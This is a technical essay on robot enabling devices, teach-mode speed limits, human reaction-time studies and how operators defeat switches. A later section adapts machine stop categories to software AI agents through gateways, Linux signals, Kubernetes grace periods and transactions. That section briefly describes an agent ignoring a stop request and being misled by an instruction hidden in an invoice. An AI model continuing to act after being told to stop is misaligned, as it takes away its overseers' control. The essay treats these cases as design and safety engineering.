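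In one arrangement in the ManualsLib catalogue, a grip with an enabling switch hangs on the interlock at the gate. The machine can run automatically while the grip hangs there, but it can move only under manual control once somebody takes the grip off. A technician who takes the grip inside therefore can't forget to change the mode, and nobody can return the machine to automatic while she still has it there.

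In teach mode, the pendant is the *single point of control*, so the robot accepts motion commands only from it. The start button on the main panel and commands from the computer that runs the production line have no effect. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 already had this rule for portable control stations, and the 2025 robot standard gives it its own clause among the safety functions. The rule applies only to starting, so every emergency stop remains active.

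OSHA wants the person teaching a robot to have control of the associated equipment as well, because single point of control of the robot is not enough if other equipment can move. In a welding cell, for example, a positioner may turn the workpiece, and a neighbouring robot may reach into the same space. The integrator has to either bring that equipment under the pendant and the enabling device or keep it stopped for the whole session. Otherwise, the technician can stop her own robot by releasing the device and still be hit by the neighbouring one.

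ISO counts a hand-held unit as a teach pendant if a person can use it to program, move or actuate the robot. The requirements for pendants therefore apply to a tablet that can move the arm, but not to one that only displays values.

She stands where she can see the torch and step back, then presses the enabling device to its middle position. The drives may now come on and the brakes release, but the arm should not move. When she presses a motion key, the arm moves at no more than 250 mm/s. A short first movement is sensible, because the direction on the key may not match the one she has in mind.

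When the torch is where the operator wants it, she should release the motion key first and the enabling device second. The arm then stops under ordinary control before the enabling device triggers a protective stop. She stores the point and can rest her hand while she thinks about the next one. If she releases the enabling device first at each of 300 points, the robot makes 300 protective stops while moving, which can wear the brakes if those stops are category 0.

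If releasing the enabling device causes a category 2 stop, the motors still have power when the operator bends down to look at the torch. If she has to change a part on the torch, she needs lockout.

At the end of the session she leaves the cell with the pendant, checks that nobody else is inside and closes the gate. She resets the safeguard at a button outside the fence, where she can see the cell, then turns the key back to automatic and gives a separate start command. None of the earlier steps may start the robot. OSHA's 1987 guidelines already required people to close the gate and operate a control outside the barrier before automatic operation could resume.

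### What the speed limit achieves

The limit of 250 mm/s gives the technician time to react. If she needs 0.5 s to open or clench her hand after an unexpected movement, the arm travels 0.5 s × 250 mm/s = 125 mm. At 2 m/s, a moderate speed for a robot in production, it would travel 1 m. The robot then needs time to stop. The following table assumes that the control system takes another 0.1 s to respond and that the arm brakes at 5 m/s², which gives a braking distance of v² / (2 × 5 m/s²) from speed v.

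| Phase | At 250 mm/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The technician reacts (0.5 s) | 125 mm | 1,000 mm |
| The control system responds (0.1 s) | 25 mm | 200 mm |
| The arm brakes | 6 mm | 400 mm |
| Total | 156 mm | 1,600 mm |

Increasing the arm's speed from 250 mm/s to 2 m/s makes it travel eight times as far during the reaction time and 64 times as far while braking, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The arm's kinetic energy also grows with the square of the speed, so a moving mass of 100 kg has about 3 J at 250 mm/s and 200 J at 2 m/s.

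If the torch is 400 mm from the technician's shoulder and starts moving towards her at 250 mm/s, she has about 1.5 s to react. At 2 m/s the arm needs all 400 mm just to brake, so it would hit her even if she reacted instantly.

The limit doesn't prevent every contact. When she teaches a weld, her hand may be only 100 mm from the torch, less than the 156 mm in the table. If she reacted equally fast, the arm would have to move at about 160 mm/s to stop in time. In the table that IBF Solutions reproduces from part 2 of the robot standard, 250 mm/s is the upper bound for a value chosen for each application, so the integrator can set this lower limit. Many tasks near a fixture should probably have a limit below 250 mm/s.

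The protection a speed limit gives also depends on which part of the robot it covers. A technician often keeps the torch tip in place and turns the torch around it. The tip's speed is then zero, but if the torch turns at 30° per second, a part of the arm 1 m from the tip moves at about 520 mm/s, more than twice the limit. A controller that checks only the tip's speed doesn't protect the technician from the arm's elbow. OSHA recommends reduced speed for "any part of the application", which is the safer reading.

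### Testing at full speed

Some faults in a robot program show only at production speed. For example, the arm may overshoot a corner, or its hose may whip against the fixture. To allow testing for these faults, the 2025 standard retains a second manual mode, *manual high speed*, which lets a person stay inside the fence while the robot runs at up to full speed.

The enabling device can't protect her in this mode as it does at 250 mm/s, because under the same assumptions an arm moving at 2 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop. DGUV therefore requires a protected position for the person, with at least 0.5 m between the fence and the robot, in addition to the enabling device and the hold-to-run control. The integrator can provide this space by restricting the robot's range. DGUV also requires that the mode be selected deliberately, through its own position on the selector or an additional selector.

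The half metre is a strip that the arm can't enter, so the restriction has to include the distance the arm needs to stop. If a safety function detects the arm crossing a boundary at 2 m/s, the arm travels another 200 mm while the control system responds and 400 mm more while it brakes. The boundary has to be at least 0.6 m further in than the edge of the strip. A solid mechanical stop needs less room. The technician has to stay within the strip, but no switch checks whether she does.

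The enabling device still lets her end the test before the torch hits the fixture, and it stops the robot if she stumbles. But if she could see the fault just as well through a window or on a camera, she should run the test in automatic mode with the gate closed.

### Several people in the cell

A trainee who enters the robot cell with a technician can't rely on the technician's enabling device. If the arm swings towards the trainee, the technician may see nothing unusual and keep her grip. Each person inside needs a device, and the control system should permit motion only while every device is in the middle position. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 already required this of the control system where more than one enabling device was in use. The trainee's device can be a simple grip without motion keys, since only one pendant may command the robot.

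Each additional device adds unintended stops. If each person's grip slips once every 20 minutes on average, two people will stop the robot about every 10 minutes and four people about every 5. These stops are a good reason to keep visitors outside the fence, but they don't justify letting visitors in without a device.

The control system can detect how many enabling devices are connected but not how many people are in the cell, so the robot can still move if three people enter with two devices. A rack at the gate helps if the machine can't leave manual mode until every device is returned, but this still relies on each person taking one.

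A pendant with two enabling switches, one for each hand, needs different logic. One person should be able to change hands without stopping the robot, so holding either switch in its middle position is enough to keep the robot enabled. But fully squeezing one switch must stop the robot even if the other is in the middle position. The enabling contacts are open in both position 1 (released) and position 3 (fully squeezed), so the controller can't distinguish these positions from those contacts alone. It needs another contact that changes in only one of the two positions, and the designer has to treat that contact as part of the safety function. The switch standard allows such auxiliary contacts but doesn't prescribe what they do.

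### What changed in 2025

The 2025 edition of the robot standard is stricter about how robots keep to the 250 mm/s limit. Before it was published, KEBA's specialists highlighted the rule that Class II robots must safely monitor their speed in teach mode. Class II includes all robots except very weak ones that pose no significant hazard. Safe monitoring means that a safety function, separate from the motion-planning software, measures the speed and stops the arm if it exceeds the limit.

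The difference shows when the motion software fails. Suppose the arm is moving at 250 mm/s and a fault makes it accelerate at 5 m/s² towards 2 m/s. Without monitoring, it reaches 2 m/s after 0.35 s, before the technician has reacted. Given her reaction time of 0.5 s and the control system's response time of 0.1 s, the arm travels about 1.3 m before it stops. If a speed monitor triggers the stop 0.06 s after the fault begins, the arm has reached only 550 mm/s and stops within about 55 mm, possibly before she notices the fault.

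The 156 mm in the table therefore holds only if something enforces the 250 mm/s limit. For this reason, part 2 gives reduced speed the same default performance level (PL) as the enabling function, PL d. IBF Solutions gives PL b as the usual level for Class I robots.

Part 2 makes reduced speed mandatory but requires the enabling function only under certain conditions. An enabling device adds little on a small robot that can't exert enough force to injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work next to people, already let designers leave the device out if inherently safe design or safety-rated limits reduced the risk as much. The 2025 edition absorbed that specification. Designers can't leave it out on the robot in the welding cell, because its torch can burn someone even if the arm is weak.

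The changes also apply in the American standard, R15.06-2025, which according to ANSI was published on 29 October 2025, replaced the 2012 edition and adopts the content of both parts of ISO 10218. An older pendant may therefore meet the standard that applied when its robot was built but lack a monitored speed limit. Before anyone enters a cell with such a robot, the owner should ask the manufacturer which part of the controller enforces the 250 mm/s limit and what happens if that part fails.

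## How operators react and how enabling devices are defeated

A three-position switch protects a technician surprised by a robot only if she lets go or clenches her hand before the arm reaches her. Experiments have measured how quickly people react, but there is much less evidence on what they do with their hands. The switch also gives no protection if something other than her hand is holding it.

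### Release, squeeze or neither

The note in the American standard R15.06 that justifies the third position mentions tests but gives no reference for them. *Machinery Safeguarding Design*, a trade article in Control Design, attributes the same claim to "studies and anecdotal information". *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, a paper by Miyauchi, Fukui and other engineers at the switch manufacturer IDEC, cites the American note and tests at a research institute of Japan's labour ministry.

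They probably mean an experiment in *Improvement of Operation Devices Suitable for Aged Workers* (Fukaya, Ikeda and colleagues, 1993), a report by the institute's researchers. Sixteen people aged 60 or over and nine younger ones stood in front of an industrial robot, holding a control box in both hands. The robot worked while they held down a green button, and a red emergency stop button was in the middle of the box. After some practice, they were told to keep pressing green and to hit red in the unlikely event that the robot ran out of control. A few seconds later the arm swept past half a metre in front of them or rushed to within about 20 cm of them, sometimes knocking a piece of polystyrene foam at them as it came.

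As people felt in greater danger, they went from holding the green button to letting go, then to hitting the emergency stop, and finally to pressing the green button harder. The researchers had not expected the last reaction, which they attribute to an inborn reflex that bends the thumb. Pressing harder kept the robot running on this control box, so they proposed a three-position switch and built a prototype.

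The experiment shows that some people squeeze, but Fukaya and colleagues don't report how many. Each person experienced only one of the three movements, so about eight people experienced each. Participants pressed a button with a thumb, whereas operators use the whole hand on many enabling devices. Nobody measured how hard participants pressed, so it is unclear whether a startled grip would reach the third position, which takes about 15 N on one of IDEC's switches and 25 N on another.

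The third position is still worth having, because it costs little and a few people do squeeze harder. The people who kept pressing as before are a bigger problem. Someone who doesn't yet feel threatened keeps the switch in its enabling position, so the robot keeps moving whether the switch has two positions or three.

Newer research has looked more at how people feel around robots than at how they grip an enabling device. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked alongside a robot arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but speed affected their behaviour less than it affected these ratings.

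### How long people take to react

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes an experiment in which nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button whenever it went past its usual end point, which happened three times in every 20 to 30 movements. The longer project report, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), also describes a 1984 Japanese test in which 11 people pressed a pendant button to raise a robot and it moved towards them instead.

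In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) timed nine people aged 64 to 75 and four in their early twenties as they stopped a robot that started unexpectedly. In preliminary trials with a smaller robot, people rested a hand on its arm and felt it move.

| Experiment | Situation | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese test of 1984 | Robot approaches instead of rising | 0.53 s |
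| Helander and colleagues | Watching an arm at 150 mm/s | 0.40 s |
| | Watching an arm at 250 mm/s | 0.31 s |
| | Watching an arm at 450 mm/s | 0.25 s |
| Fukaya, main trials | Only watching the robot | 0.26 s (older), 0.24 s (younger) |
| | Watching while reading numbers aloud | 0.38 s (older), 0.31 s (younger) |
| Fukaya, preliminary trials | Hand on the button, robot starts within 10 s | 0.39 s |
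| | Hand on the button, reading for 2–3 minutes | 0.61 s |
| | Hand off the button, reading for 2–3 minutes | 0.92 s |

The men in the American experiment reacted sooner to a faster arm, probably because they could see the error more easily, so tripling the speed increased the overrun only from 60 mm to 109 mm. But they expected the arm to overrun and had nothing else to do. A technician teaching a weld is looking at the torch and thinking about the next point, which is closer to the conditions in which Fukaya's participants slowed down. In tests on nine people, Beauchamp (1989, *A study of human performance*) found that the arm also travelled further when they had a more demanding task, when the light was poor or when the movement began at the edge of their vision.

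The 0.5 s reaction time behind the earlier stopping distance of 156 mm is therefore a fair average, but many people will be slower. In the Japanese test, the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 s. At 250 mm/s the arm covers 355 mm in that time, which raises the total stopping distance to 386 mm.

The Japanese researchers used this slower figure to derive a speed limit of 140 mm/s. At that speed an arm moves about 200 mm in 1.42 s, and they assumed that a person's face would be at least that far away. Beauchamp recommended 170 mm/s for robots without a dead-man switch, an older name for a switch that stops the machine when released. Helander and Karwan call the 250 mm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and report that members of the standards committees recognised this. Its arbitrariness is another reason for integrators to set a lower limit for close work.

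An enabling device saves the time it takes to reach for a button. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), 12 men aged 21 to 30 lifted their fingers from a touch pad when a robot moved erratically, then pressed the emergency stop on the same pendant. The reach took 0.11 to 0.17 s on average, depending on the button's size and position. An enabling device would have triggered the stop as soon as they lifted their fingers. The men had each practised 20 times, so a startled operator would probably take longer. In Fukaya's preliminary trials, having the hand away from the button added about 0.3 s, during which an arm at 250 mm/s moves roughly 80 mm.

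### Accidents during teaching and repair

Helander and Karwan cite an early Swedish study that counted 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one for every 45 years of robot operation. Industrial presses, which had a reputation as the most dangerous machines in industry, had one for every 50 years of operation. A common cause of the robot accidents was pressing the wrong control.

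A second Swedish study covered 36 accidents. Thirteen happened during programming, maintenance or start-up, and 14 happened while somebody was adjusting the flow of material. However, 28 of the 36 involved simple manipulators used mainly for moving material, so the figures may not apply to robots.

A 1977 Japanese survey, cited by Collins, found that 33% of robot injuries involved programming. Erroneous robot movements caused half of these injuries, and faults in the machines working with the robot caused the other half. This supports connecting the enabling device to neighbouring equipment as well as the robot.

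A third of injuries is a large share if teaching takes up little of a robot's time. If teaching took up 2% of operating hours, for example, its risk per hour would be about 24 times as high as during the rest of the robot's operation. The survey figures don't include hours, so the true ratio could be quite different.

A robot can also move unexpectedly because of its geometry, without a fault or a wrong key press. Near a *singularity*, a pose in which the arm loses a direction of movement, a small movement of the torch can make some joints turn very fast. The Association for Advancing Automation's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* describes a requirement that a robot in teach mode stop before correcting for a singularity, warn the operator and wait for a response. The operator can then step back or choose a different point.

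These accident figures date from before three-position switches were required on new American robots, so they can't show whether the third position has prevented injuries.

### How people get round the switch

IEC 60204-1 requires designers to select and position enabling devices so that people are as unlikely as possible to defeat them. *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, a second paper by IDEC engineers Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, includes this rule.

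The crudest way to defeat an enabling switch is to tape or wedge it. Any tight wrapping works on a two-position switch. A three-position switch is harder to defeat this way because too much force opens the contacts again, but a wide range of force keeps them closed. The switches that Miyauchi and colleagues describe need about 3 N to reach the middle position and at least 15 N to reach the third. They also tolerate about 1 mm of slackening before they turn off. These tolerances keep the robot running when a tired hand shifts slightly, but they also make the switch easier to wedge.

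Tampering can easily matter more than the reliability of the electronics. Suppose an enabling system has a PFH of 10⁻⁶, the upper limit of PL d, and a technician tests it before each eight-hour shift. A hidden fault would leave her unprotected for about four millionths of the time on average. If she wedges the switch in one session out of 50, she is unprotected in 2% of sessions, which is 5,000 times as high, and a higher performance level wouldn't reduce that 2%.

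A technician can also hand the device to a colleague outside the fence. The switch still works as designed, but the person holding it is not the one in danger. If the arm moves towards the technician, her colleague has no reason to flinch, so he has to notice the danger and decide to let go. At best he will react like the men in Helander's experiment, and he will be slower if he is talking to somebody.

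The hardest form of defeat to detect is inattention, when the technician holds an unmodified switch correctly while she reads a drawing or looks for a dropped screw. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, warns supervisors that experienced workers can become complacent or inattentive over time.

Operators have practical reasons for defeating enabling devices. Miyauchi and colleagues report that teaching a robot can take all day, and that as the operator concentrates on the work, her grip loosens or tightens until the robot stops. Some pendants in the 1980s were also heavy. *Human-Machine Interfaces in Industrial Robotics* (Parsons and Mavor, 1988) cites a study of ten pendants in which many weighed 8 to 15 lb (3.6 to 6.8 kg) and some were too big for one hand, although Parsons and Mavor found that most pendants were much lighter.

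Time pressure is another reason. Fukaya and colleagues interviewed supervisors at workplaces such as ports and automated warehouses, spoke to about 30 older people and surveyed about 200 machine designers. They heard that workers were reluctant to stop a machine because a stop could mean overtime or a late shipment, restarting was complicated, and clearing a fault without stopping looked skilful. During troubleshooting and maintenance, workers temporarily disabled interlocks because they had to be close to the machine with the power on. The survey gives no percentages, so we can't tell from it how often people bypass safeguards.

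Some jobs are impossible in the modes provided. Suppose a fault appears only at production speed, and the technician needs a free hand to hold a probe against a cable. Teach mode is too slow, and manual high-speed mode requires both her hands. If the integrator provides no other way to find the fault, she will be tempted to wedge the enabling switch.

### Making tampering harder or pointless

A controller can check that a switch changes state, not just that it is closed. Fukaya and colleagues did this for two-hand controls, which people can defeat by fixing one button down. Their circuit gave permission only if both buttons were pressed within 100 ms of each other. In a test, the gap averaged 17 ms among 29 people aged 55 or over and 12 ms among nine people aged 20 to 23. The longest gap was 180 ms, but anyone who misses the limit can try again.

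An enabling device has to stay pressed for longer, so the controller needs a different check. It could require a full release when the robot enters manual mode and again before it stores each point. The technician should be releasing the switch at each point anyway, so the check adds almost no work for her. Someone who had taped the switch would have to undo the tape 300 times in a 300-point program. The check doesn't help during a long test run in which nobody stores points.

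A sensor in the grip could detect a human hand, for instance by its effect on an electric field or by small variations in its pressure. The sensor would have to work through welding gloves, and the robot would stop every time it missed a real hand, giving people another reason to tamper with the device. It also couldn't distinguish the technician's hand from that of her colleague outside the fence.

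Switches that take less force to operate reduce the strain of holding them. According to Fukui and colleagues, no standard specified the operating force before 2006, and manufacturers found it by trial and error for each new pendant. In *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues designed a grip that older and less experienced workers could operate easily. But a strap also needs less force to keep an easier switch in the enabled position.

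It is better to remove the reason for tampering. Parsons and Mavor note that in many installations, especially in assembly, robot movements are only a small part of the program. People can write the rest at a terminal outside the fence. For faults that appear only at production speed, the integrator can provide a camera and a permanently wired measuring point so that nobody has to be inside the fence. A quick restart after a stop also helps. Some work, such as aligning a torch precisely, will still require a person inside.

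### What a held switch proves

Closed enabling contacts show only that the force on the switch is within a certain range, unless the contacts have failed. Very different situations can produce the same signal.

| Situation | Enabling contacts |
|---|---|
| The technician watches the torch | Closed |
| She reads a drawing while holding the switch | Closed |
| She sees the arm move but doesn't yet feel in danger | Closed |
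| A colleague outside the fence holds the switch | Closed |
| A strap holds the switch | Closed |
| She drops the pendant or clenches her fist hard enough | Open |

The enabling device is good at detecting when a person loses control of their hand, but it gives only indirect evidence of attention. Fukaya tried to reduce the dependence on attention by mounting a stop button on the robot's arm, where the operator rested a hand. If the arm started unexpectedly, it was supposed to push the button against the hand and stop itself. People did stop the robot slightly sooner, but they were just as quick when it moved away from the hand as when it moved towards it, so they were still noticing the movement and pressing the button themselves. Keeping their own arm in that position also tired them.

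## Choosing stop categories for a software agent

To choose a stop category for a machine, the designer starts by considering what happens when the power goes off. A software agent has no motor to disconnect from power, so the designer first has to establish what the agent's effects depend on. The designer can then follow most of the procedure for machines.

### What corresponds to power

An agent needs computation, usually in two places, because its own program runs on one computer and the language model that produces each next step often runs on another company's servers. The program also needs credentials, a network connection and tools that accept its calls. A stop can remove any one of these and still leave something running.

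| What the stop removes | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | New steps | Commands that the program has already started |
| The agent's program | New calls from this program | Requests already sent, and other programs with the same credentials |
| Credentials | Calls to services that check them | The program itself, and calls to services that accept a token until it expires |
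| Network access | Calls to other computers | Local work, such as deleting files, and jobs already running elsewhere |
| Tool connections | Calls through those tools | Anything the program can reach by another route |

Removing the tool connections comes closest to safe torque off (STO), which leaves the drive's supply connected. A designer can route every tool call through a *gateway*, a separate program that forwards or blocks calls. Once the gateway blocks every call, the agent can keep computing but can't affect other systems unless it has another way to reach them. An agent that can run commands may well have one, such as a password stored in a file. An emergency stop should therefore both close the gateway and end the agent's program, so that one still works if the other fails, as with two contactors in series on a machine.

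A revoked credential can keep working for a while because some services check a token's signature and expiry time without confirming with the issuer that it hasn't been revoked. If such a token is valid for an hour and is revoked after five minutes, those services will accept it for another 55 minutes.

### A safe state for unfinished work

An electric robot arm is usually safe once it has stopped and its brakes are closed, but a software agent may stop after deleting the old version of a customer database and before writing the new one. An agent's safe state therefore has to include the condition in which it leaves its work. An agent that moves money could reasonably be considered in a safe state when no further calls reach the bank, every transfer has happened either completely or not at all, and a record shows which transfers happened.

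The safe state for an agent, as for a machine, depends on the hazard. If the agent is sending customer data to a stranger, the stop has to cut off outgoing traffic at once, even if that leaves a few transfers unfinished.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez, who surveyed forty AI governance instruments, reports that such provisions rarely define a safe state and that none of the instruments fully describes what a stop must preserve. The designer therefore has to define a safe state for each agent.

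### From signals to stop categories

Linux, the operating system on most servers, uses *signals* to control running programs. The signal SIGKILL ends a program immediately. According to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, no program can catch, block or ignore it, so it works even if the program's own code is at fault. If a program survives SIGKILL, the operating system has a bug, according to the GNU C Library manual. The manual recommends the signal only as a last resort, because the program has no chance to save its state first.

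SIGTERM is a request for a program to end. The program can finish its work and clean up first, or it can ignore the request. A category 1 stop for an agent sends SIGTERM, allows a limited time to finish, then sends SIGKILL.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, does this by default. It puts programs into isolated *containers* and groups these into *pods*. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a pod starts a 30 s grace period. If the designer has defined a clean-up command, it runs first. Kubernetes then sends SIGTERM to the first process in each container, and sends SIGKILL to anything still running when the grace period ends. The clean-up command counts towards the 30 s, so if it takes 25 s, the agent has only 5 s left.

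A third signal, SIGSTOP, freezes a program with its memory and permissions intact until SIGCONT resumes it. This resembles category 2, but category 2 is a controlled stop, and SIGSTOP halts a program in the middle of its work. The machine equivalent would be an uncontrolled stop with the power left on, and the IEC has no category for that. In a category 2 stop, the program finishes its current work, starts nothing new and waits.

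| Stop category | Machine | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | The gateway closes and SIGKILL ends the program |
| 1 | The motor brakes, then power goes off | The agent refuses new work and finishes what it has begun; SIGKILL follows after the grace period |
| 2 | The motor brakes and power stays on | The agent finishes what it has begun and waits, keeping its memory and permissions |

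A category 2 stop needs monitoring in both machines and software agents. For an agent, the gateway can watch for tool calls during the pause and trigger SIGKILL if one arrives.

### Twenty transfers at once

Suppose an agent has 20 transfers of €500 in progress at any time. Each transfer debits one account and credits another 2 s later, so the agent completes 20 / 2 = 10 transfers per second.

If somebody sends SIGKILL, up to 20 debits remain without credits. As much as €10,000 has left the payers' accounts and reached nobody.

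In a category 1 stop, the agent refuses new transfers and completes the open ones. The last one finishes after 2 s, and the program ends without using the rest of its 30 s. If a transfer hangs because the bank's server doesn't reply, SIGKILL cuts it off at 30 s. Somebody then has to reconcile it by hand, comparing the agent's log with the bank's records. Repeating the credit without checking would be a mistake, because the bank may have made the payment even though its reply never arrived.

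SIGSTOP also interrupts all 20 transfers halfway. If the agent locks both accounts during a transfer so that nobody else can change the balances, up to 40 accounts stay locked. A pause from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. would block them for 14 hours. The bank could release the locks automatically after a minute, but then the balances might change during the pause, and the agent would resume with outdated figures. Letting the agent finish its open transfers before it pauses avoids both problems and takes only 2 s.

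Even a well-timed pause preserves less for a software agent than for a machine. When a robot arm restarts, the workpiece is usually where it was, but prices, balances and other people's decisions change while an agent waits. The agent also resumes with whatever caused the trouble still in its memory, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice that made it pay the wrong people. A pause therefore suits an agent waiting for approval better than one suspected of a fault.

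### What the grace period guarantees

The Kubernetes sequence resembles SS1-t, the timed version of safe stop 1. In both, a timer ends the stop whether or not the controlled part succeeded, so the agent's designer can rely on SIGKILL but not on transfers finishing first.

The Kubernetes timer is also less dependable than a safety-rated one. It depends on ordinary software on each server, and if that software restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. With a 30 s grace period, a restart after 29 s extends the stop to about a minute. If 30 s is a safety limit, something outside Kubernetes has to enforce it.

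The default of 30 s is also much longer than this agent needs. It is 15 times as long as a transfer takes, whereas the lathe's timer left only a small margin above the stopping time. A working agent doesn't use the extra time, but one that ignores SIGTERM continues at 10 transfers per second and starts about 300 more, worth €150,000. With a grace period of 5 s, it would start about 50, worth €25,000. But if the bank sometimes takes 20 s to reply, a 5 s limit would cut off transfers that are working normally. The designer should measure how long transfers take on a slow day and set the grace period slightly above that.

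An agent may never receive the request to stop. Kubernetes sends SIGTERM only to the first process in a container, which is often a small script that starts the agent. If the script doesn't pass the signal on, the agent works normally for 30 s until Kubernetes kills it in the middle of 20 transfers. A simple test is to send SIGTERM under load and check that no new transfers start.

Ramp monitoring also has a software equivalent. After the stop command, the number of open transfers should only fall. A gateway that counts them can refuse any new transfer and trigger SIGKILL the first time the agent attempts one, so none of the 300 extra transfers go through.

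The gateway must outlast the agent for this to work. By default, the containers in a pod receive SIGTERM in no particular order, so the gateway or the log could shut down before the agent. Kubernetes avoids this for containers declared as *sidecars*, which receive the signal only after the main containers have ended. This order is the software equivalent of a predetermined shutdown sequence, but it holds only within the grace period. If the agent is still running when the period expires, Kubernetes ends all the remaining containers together.

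An operator can skip the wait with a forced deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its list without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended, and allows a new pod with the same name. If the server has lost contact, the old agent may still be making transfers while the new one starts on the same invoices. A replacement agent should start only after confirmation that its predecessor has ended, just as the lathe's guard opens only after the spindle stops.

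### Where the comparison with power breaks down

An agent's effects can continue after its program has ended, whereas a machine does nothing more once it is at rest with no stored energy. A payment scheduled for the next morning still goes out, a rented server keeps running up charges, and any subagents carry on unless the stop reaches them too. The closest parallel is a cylinder that stays pressurised after a machine's supply is off. A technician can find the cylinder on a drawing, but nobody can document in advance everything an agent will start. The gateway should therefore log every call that could have a lasting effect, so that people have a list to work through after a stop.

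A controlled stop also depends on the software that may be causing the trouble. A mechanical brake can stop a machine when its drive is faulty, but an agent's half-finished transfer can be completed from outside only if the designer has provided a way to do it.

The weakness is worse if the stop depends on the language model, which is the least predictable part of the system. If the agent responds to SIGTERM by adding a message to the model's input that asks it to wrap up, the model's output can contain new tool calls, including wrong ones. Ordinary code should refuse new work and complete the open transfers without calling the model.

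### Making a sudden stop harmless

A software agent has to tolerate sudden termination, just as a machine has to tolerate power cuts, because servers fail and Linux sometimes sends SIGKILL, for example when memory runs out. An agent that is dangerous to kill is therefore dangerous even without a stop button. This is a strong argument for making a category 0 stop acceptable before considering a more elaborate one.

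The best remedy is an *atomic transaction*, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. The database records a transfer's debit and credit provisionally, then makes both final in a single step called the commit. If the agent stops before the commit, the database discards both. Killing the agent during 20 uncommitted transfers therefore cancels all 20 without losing any money.

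The agent may still repeat a payment after a restart if it stopped just after the commit but before recording it. The designer can prevent this by giving each transfer a unique number, which the agent stores before sending the request. The bank then ignores a second request with the same number.

An atomic transaction normally needs both accounts to be in the same database. When they are at different banks, the designer can use *compensating actions*, which reverse a completed step with a new one. If the credit fails, for instance, the first bank returns the money to the payer. The payer may still have incurred an overdraft fee in the meantime, and some actions can't really be reversed. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read the original. Such actions should come last in a task or wait for a person's approval.

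A killed agent can't complete or reverse its unfinished transfers, so a separate recovery program has to do it. The agent must therefore record each step before taking it, and the recovery program needs its own credentials, limited to completing or reversing the recorded transfers. An emergency stop that revokes every credential at once also disables the recovery program, just as a contactor that cuts power to the magnetic chuck along with the motor can release the workpiece.

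Some programs go further and have no special shutdown procedure. In this approach, known as *crash-only design*, the program keeps everything important outside its own memory and performs the same recovery at every start. Killing the program is the normal way to stop it, so the recovery runs regularly, whereas a clean-up routine that runs only in emergencies is much more likely to contain undiscovered errors. After an emergency stop, however, the recovery should only settle unfinished work, and new transfers should wait until a person permits them.

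### What trading firms can cancel

Financial firms already have to design stops for autonomous software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms whose algorithms trade on EU markets to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality". Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, since otherwise they could only cancel everything.

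ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, allows a trading firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one physical button for all its systems. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. An order is an offer to buy or sell, and once somebody accepts it, the firm holds a *position* that gains or loses value with the market. Suppose an algorithm buys €10 million of shares and is about to sell matching contracts to offset the risk. If it is stopped between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without protection, and a 2% fall in their price costs it €200,000. By contrast, the half-finished transfers in the earlier example keep their value while somebody sorts them out.

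The European Commission therefore requires that, in addition to the kill function, a firm be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions and have arrangements for managing the orders and positions left behind. The kill function is a category 0 stop for orders, and people or other programs then have to deal with the positions.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to operate a kill function that can cancel a member's orders. A member can ask the venue to use it when a technical problem prevents the member from deleting its own orders. The venue can also use it when it finds erroneous duplicate orders. A bank or cloud provider could offer the same service for software agents, and it would work even if all the customer's own systems had failed.

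Firms must stress-test their controls, including the kill function, each year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This is sensible because a faulty algorithm may itself be flooding the system. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes retesting an algorithm after changes to its kill switch logic as good practice. It also says that firms using outside providers should be able to suspend trading without the provider's consent. A company that rents its agent from a supplier should insist on the same right.

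### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty order router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated old code that no longer registered when an order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in 4 million trades.

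When the router stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in others. Cancelling every open order at that moment would not have changed either position. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

A category 1 stop would have worked badly here. The old code kept sending orders for each customer order no matter how many shares it had already traded. If told to refuse new customer orders and finish the current ones, the router would never have finished, because the fault left it unable to detect when an order was complete. It averaged about 1,500 trades per second (4,000,000 / 2,700 s), so a 30 s grace period would have allowed about 44,000 more trades before the cut-off.

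Knight's staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the router, and the SEC concluded that the firm needed such guidance for malfunctioning systems. The staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old code there too. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been much cheaper. If the loss grew evenly, each minute cost about $10 million.

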